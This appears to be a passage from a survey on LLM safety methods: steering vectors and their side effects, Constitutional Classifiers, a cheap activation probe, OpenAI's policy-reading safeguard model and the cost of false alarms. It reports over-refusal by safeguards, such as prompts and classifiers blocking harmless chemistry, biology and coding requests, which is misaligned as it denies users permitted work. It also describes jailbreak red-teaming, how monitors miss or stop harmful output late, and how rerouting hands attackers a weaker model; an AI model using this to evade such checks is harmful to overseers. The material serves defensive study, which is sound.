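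Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into thousands of separate features, may deserve a better score. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to choose and label the features and got results close to LoRA's. Sparse autoencoders would still be well behind prompting.

The simple difference between averages was much better at detecting concepts than at steering. Given one text with a concept and one without, it scored the one with the concept higher about 94 percent of the time, slightly more often than prompting did. This supports using activations to decide when to intervene, as SCANS and *Chain of Risk* do, even if a plain vector is a poor way to change the output.

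AxBench doesn't test safety, however. Prompting a model to mention a bridge is easy, but a safety prompt has to work even when the user is trying to defeat it. On Llama-2-7B, the safety prompt Self-Reminder stopped the adaptive attack almost as well as BarrierSteer, but the model then refused 68 percent of harmless questions. On Ministral-8B, Self-Reminder had no effect on the attack.

Prompts also don't reliably reduce over-refusal. Cao and colleagues tested a published prompt designed to prevent it, which lowered refusals of safe XSTest questions from 58 to 36 percent on Llama-2-7b-chat but raised them from 14 to 46 percent on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Prompts are the better choice for adding content or setting a style, but the selective activation methods have so far had better results at resisting jailbreaks without refusing harmless requests.

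### Side effects on other behaviour

A steering vector can change behaviour unrelated to its purpose. Siu and colleagues applied five steering methods to three chat models and measured the effects on 18 datasets. Methods based on the difference between averages worked best for reducing bias, while results for reducing hallucination were mixed. Steering against hallucination also changed how often models agreed with political opinions. Depending on the model, the shift ranged from 25 points to the right to 28 points to the left.

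*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured side effects on a larger scale. The researchers steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each, such as conciseness or taking initiative, and had another model rate the answers from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours. Each steering vector changed between 22 and 33 other behaviours on average. The typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors.

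Most of the variation is between longer, more thorough answers and shorter, plainer ones. Safety vectors may have fewer side effects than others. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards detecting harmful intent affected 9 other behaviours, while steering towards initiative affected 36. These vectors were active on every token, so the figures don't show how much a selective method would reduce the side effects.

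Researchers often check for side effects by measuring the angle between two vectors, on the assumption that vectors at right angles don't interfere. Ong and colleagues found that this angle explains at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects. It can't predict them in general because the angle between two vectors is the same whichever one is used for steering, but the side effects are not. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. A vector at a wide angle to the refusal direction can still weaken refusals.

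One forecasting method estimates how a steering vector's effect spreads through later layers, using only text from the unsteered model. It correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78 percent of the cases where it predicted a large change. An operator could use it to choose which behaviours to test first, but it is wrong too often to replace the tests.

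## Safety classifiers in deployed systems

Many companies that run chat models also run a safety classifier that reads the conversation and stops the answer if it looks dangerous. An answer that passes reaches the user unchanged, so a classifier doesn't have the side effects of a steering vector. But a false alarm can make the user lose the whole answer.

Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples of what they should block. OpenAI also uses a general model that is given a written policy with each text it checks, so OpenAI can add a rule by changing the policy, without retraining the model.

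### From written rules to training data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe Anthropic's first version. It starts from a "constitution", a list of restricted and permitted subjects in ordinary language. The one for chemical weapons restricts, for example, help with obtaining controlled chemicals, and permits school chemistry and questions about common medicines. Language models then turn the list into training data:

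1. A model without safety training writes questions about every subject on the list, and harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removes refusals that slipped in.
3. Software adds variants of each text, such as translations, paraphrases and known kinds of jailbreak.
4. Anthropic fine-tunes the classifiers on the result, together with ordinary harmless conversations from contractors.

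Nobody has to label the examples one by one, because each text's label comes from the rule used to generate it. But mistakes by the model that writes the examples end up in the training data. Sharma and colleagues warn that stray refusals and off-topic answers make the classifier worse.

Adding examples of permitted subjects to those of restricted ones improved the classifiers' resistance to jailbreaks by more than 40 percent. This helps because Anthropic sets the blocking threshold by how many harmless questions the classifier may stop, so a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry more reliably can use a stricter threshold.

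### Scoring an answer as it streams

One classifier checks the question. Because chat services show an answer while the model is still writing it, a second classifier updates its score after every token of the answer. If the score passes a threshold, the service stops the answer.

The second classifier learns to predict, from the first t tokens, whether the full answer is harmful. Let y be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and let s_t be the classifier's score after t tokens. Training starts by comparing every s_t with y, much as RAD's reward model learns from unfinished comments. It then gradually replaces s_t with the highest score so far:

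p_t = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s_1 … s_t)

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. If the scores for three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, then p_3 is 0.3 at the start of training and 0.7 at the end. The final value matches how the service works, since an answer that stopped at the second token can't resume at the third.

A streaming classifier can also stop an answer too late. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, Sharma and colleagues found that 1.17 percent had already revealed something harmful by the time the classifier stopped them.

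### Results of the first version

The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that red-teamers, people whom Anthropic invited to break the system, found no universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours. A universal jailbreak gets past the safeguards on nearly all questions in a field. The abstract also reports that a different system from the one they tested increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 percent.

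About 183 red-teamers tried to get a prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Sharma and colleagues think the best reports exploited the automatic grading more than they defeated the classifiers. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so nobody could have deployed it.

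The low refusal rate and computing overhead are for a later version that covers only chemical weapons. That version blocked more than 95 percent of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the model alone, but the paper reports no human red-teaming of it. The 0.38-point increase in the refusal rate, measured on 5,000 conversations, amounts to about 19 extra refusals. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to rules like the prototype's, the false-alarm rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74 percent.

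An average over all traffic also hides which users are wrongly blocked most often. The classifiers blocked a further 3.4 percent of users' harmless chemistry questions, beyond those the model itself would have refused. They blocked 26 percent of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the small ones aren't capable enough in advanced chemistry to distinguish dangerous questions from harmless ones.

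### A cheap probe in front of a larger classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that adds far less computation. The first change was to use a single "exchange classifier" that reads the question and answer together, because an answer can look harmless to someone who hasn't seen the question. This change increased the computation needed for checking by half.

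A smaller classifier is then added in front of the exchange classifier. It uses about a third as much computation and passes on roughly a tenth of the traffic, so the pair needs about 43 percent (1/3 + 1/10) of the computation required to check everything with the larger one. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because they only trigger a second check.

In the final system, a linear probe replaces the small classifier. It computes

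score = σ(w · a + b)

where a contains the steered model's activations from all its layers and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The steered model has already calculated the activations, so the probe adds very little. Cunningham and colleagues estimate 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

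Two changes to the training make such a simple probe usable. The first averages the probe's output over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't stop an answer. The second deals with harmless openings that only sometimes lead to dangerous text. As with RAD's reward model, ordinary training would push the score for such an opening towards the average of the labels. That would suit value-filtered decoding, but Cunningham and colleagues want the score to stay low until harmful text appears.

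The training loss weights the error at each token by exp(z), where z is the averaged output before σ is applied. A token with z = −3 counts about 148 times less than one with z = 2, so the probe is barely penalized for rating the opening of a harmful conversation as harmless. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight, which trains the probe to avoid them.

If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, also reads the exchange. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The two tend to make different mistakes, and in tests they stopped more stored jailbreaks together than either did alone.

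The probe takes little compute to run, but it depends on substantial earlier training. It uses the same synthetic training data as the classifiers, and in the main experiments a larger classifier supplied the labels. Like SASA's classifier, it must be refitted for each new model.

### Results of the successor

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. A "high-risk" success in the table is a jailbreak that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

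| System | Computing cost, older system = 100 | High-risk successes | Red-teaming attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined score | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

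The saving in computation is the clearest result. If the older system added about 24 percent to the computation needed for an answer, as in the 2025 paper, the new one adds less than 1 percent. Screening accounts for only part of the saving, since a newer classifier model and better software had already cut the exchange classifier's computation by two thirds.

Cunningham and colleagues' final system refuses 0.05 percent of requests, about a third less than the 0.073 percent refused by their own version of the older system. This comparison is fairer than the one they make with the 0.38 percent figure from 2025, which came from different rules, a different threshold and a small sample. The final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones, but its rate is still only one request in 2,000, and some of those refused were presumably real attempts at misuse.

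The evidence on security is harder to interpret. Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. But at the older system's success rate, 198,000 attempts would produce only 3.7 high-risk successes on average, and would produce one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The red-teaming rounds also differed in their rewards, their questions and the model being protected. Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort. One group's failure to find a universal jailbreak therefore doesn't guarantee that none exists.

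### A model that reads the policy

A classifier like Anthropic's learns the rules only from thousands of examples, so changing the rules requires new examples and more training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two alternative models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that anyone can download. The operator supplies a policy and a text, and the model reasons in writing about whether the text breaks the policy, then gives a verdict. A games forum could, for example, write a policy against posts about cheating and use it the same day.

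This is training-free for the operator in the same sense as TIDE, because someone else trained the scorer. OpenAI made both models by fine-tuning its general gpt-oss models to apply policies. They are modelled on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for agreeing with human experts.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) shows how much this training contributes. In the internal test, a model judges each text under several policies at once and gets credit only if every judgment is correct. The other two columns give F1 scores on public test sets.

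| Model | All policies right | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, before this training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b, before this training | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

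The low percentages in the first column are partly due to the strict scoring. With five policies and independent mistakes, a model that is 86 percent accurate on each policy would get all five right 47 percent of the time, and one that is 80 percent accurate would do so 33 percent of the time. Training would then add about six points per policy, which is closer to the gains of 2.5 to 4.2 points on the public sets. The smaller model does about as well as the larger one on those sets, so most operators have little reason to pay for the larger one.

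All six models in the table read a policy, so the table doesn't compare them with dedicated classifiers. OpenAI reports only in general terms that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, and may be worth the effort for complex risks. It recommends a model that reads a policy when a harm is new or changing, when the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, when there are too few examples to train on, or when a good explanation matters more than speed. However, it warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented content that doesn't match the policy.

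In Anthropic's 2025 paper, Sharma and colleagues directly compared trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to do the same job, with no examples, with 32 examples, or with written reasoning. The trained classifiers used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, yet they blocked more jailbreak attempts, caused fewer extra refusals and needed less computation. Sonnet had no special training in applying policies, so a model with that training, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, might have narrowed the gap.

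Reasoning before every verdict also takes time and computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16 percent of all computation. To limit this, OpenAI uses small trained classifiers to select the texts that need closer review. It also sometimes runs the check while the user is reading, which avoids the delay but can let harmful text appear before the system intervenes. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI's system has the same structure as Anthropic's: a trained classifier that uses little computing power screens text before a more thorough check.

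Having the steered model assess its own conversations also saves computation. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each of Claude's answers that asks for a safety assessment. The model has already processed the conversation and stored the results, so this needs only a few extra tokens. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the most urgent ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. That rate would be far too high for blocking, since it is 20 times the share of traffic that the newer Constitutional Classifiers refuse. It is more acceptable here because the assessment comes after the answer and includes a priority score for human reviewers.

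### What a false alarm costs a user

When a safety classifier flags a request, the system can pass it to a weaker model instead of refusing. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier fires, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

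That is a hundred times the 0.05 percent in the Constitutional Classifiers++ paper, but it is measured per session, while the paper's rate is per request. If each request had an independent 0.05 percent chance of triggering an alarm, a session of 100 requests would have about a 5 percent chance of at least one. Fable's classifiers also cover a much wider range of requests, since Anthropic deliberately rerouted most questions about biology and chemistry.

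The classifiers therefore caused most people little inconvenience, but biologists hardly got to use the new model. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused or rerouted some of their test prompts.

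The classifiers also interfere with tasks outside the subjects they screen for. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites a footnote in Anthropic's benchmark table for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, than Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights and looser safeguards. The tasks had nothing to do with cyberattacks, so the difference directly measures how much false alarms lowered the score.

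Anthropic accepts many of these false alarms on purpose. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only low-risk material. In June, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their method more than 99 percent of the time, but it also causes more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

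Rerouting makes a false alarm less disruptive, but it also gives an attacker an answer from the weaker fallback model. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. Whether this matters depends on how dangerous that model is by itself.

Anthropic reduced the false alarms in biology within two months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) describes how the company spent several weeks rewriting the constitution, consulting experts, generating new training data and retraining the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, rerouting of biology questions fell by about 85 percent. A model that reads the policy would not have needed the new data or the retraining, but somebody would still have had to write better rules and test them.

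Better classifiers can't prevent all disruption to legitimate work. Fable 5 still reroutes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design because Anthropic considers these subjects useful for both medicine and weapons. These decisions are correct under Anthropic's rules, though a vaccine researcher would call them false alarms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the safeguards on Fable 5.1, released in September, produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. They are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's, because Anthropic widened the safety margin again to account for the model's greater skill at hacking.

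### When training pays for itself

Suppose a trained classifier costs F to build and a per answer to run, while a policy reader costs nothing to build and b per answer. The trained classifier becomes cheaper after

n = F / (b − a)

answers. Here is one estimate, in which the training cost is simply assumed:

- Building the classifier costs $50,000, including data, training and testing.
- Each check covers 19,930 tokens, the average length of a question and answer in the Claude.ai traffic that Sharma and colleagues sampled.
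- Reading costs $0.075 per million tokens, the price of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b in AI Viewer's *OpenAI*, a catalogue page for the model. One check then costs about $0.0015.
- The trained system uses a probe that costs nothing to run and passes 5.5 percent of traffic to a second classifier, as in Constitutional Classifiers++. The second classifier costs as much per token as the policy reader, so the average check costs about $0.00008.

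The difference is $0.00141 per answer, and the two systems break even after about 35 million answers. A service with a million answers a day gets there in five weeks, whereas one with 10,000 a day needs almost ten years. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Changed assumption | Break-even |
|---|---|
| None | 35 million answers |
| Policy text and written reasoning double the reader's cost | 17 million |
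| Building the classifier costs $500,000 | 354 million |
| Each check covers only 1,000 tokens | 705 million |
| A free, ready-made filter sends only 10 percent of traffic to the policy reader | 743 million |

The last row is close to how OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner. Most of the trained system's advantage in the first row comes from reading only a small part of the traffic in full. A policy reader can do the same with a good filter in front of it, although that filter also needs training.

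Changes in the rules or the steered model also strengthen the case for the policy reader. If the operator has to rebuild the classifier every month at the full $50,000, the classifier needs 35 million answers a month to break even.

False alarms can matter more than the difference in computing cost between the two systems. If one system wrongly flagged an additional 0.1% of all traffic, and each extra false alarm cost the operator $1.41 in lost business or support, the loss would equal that difference. For a service whose customers pay for long programming sessions, a false alarm probably costs more than $1.41.
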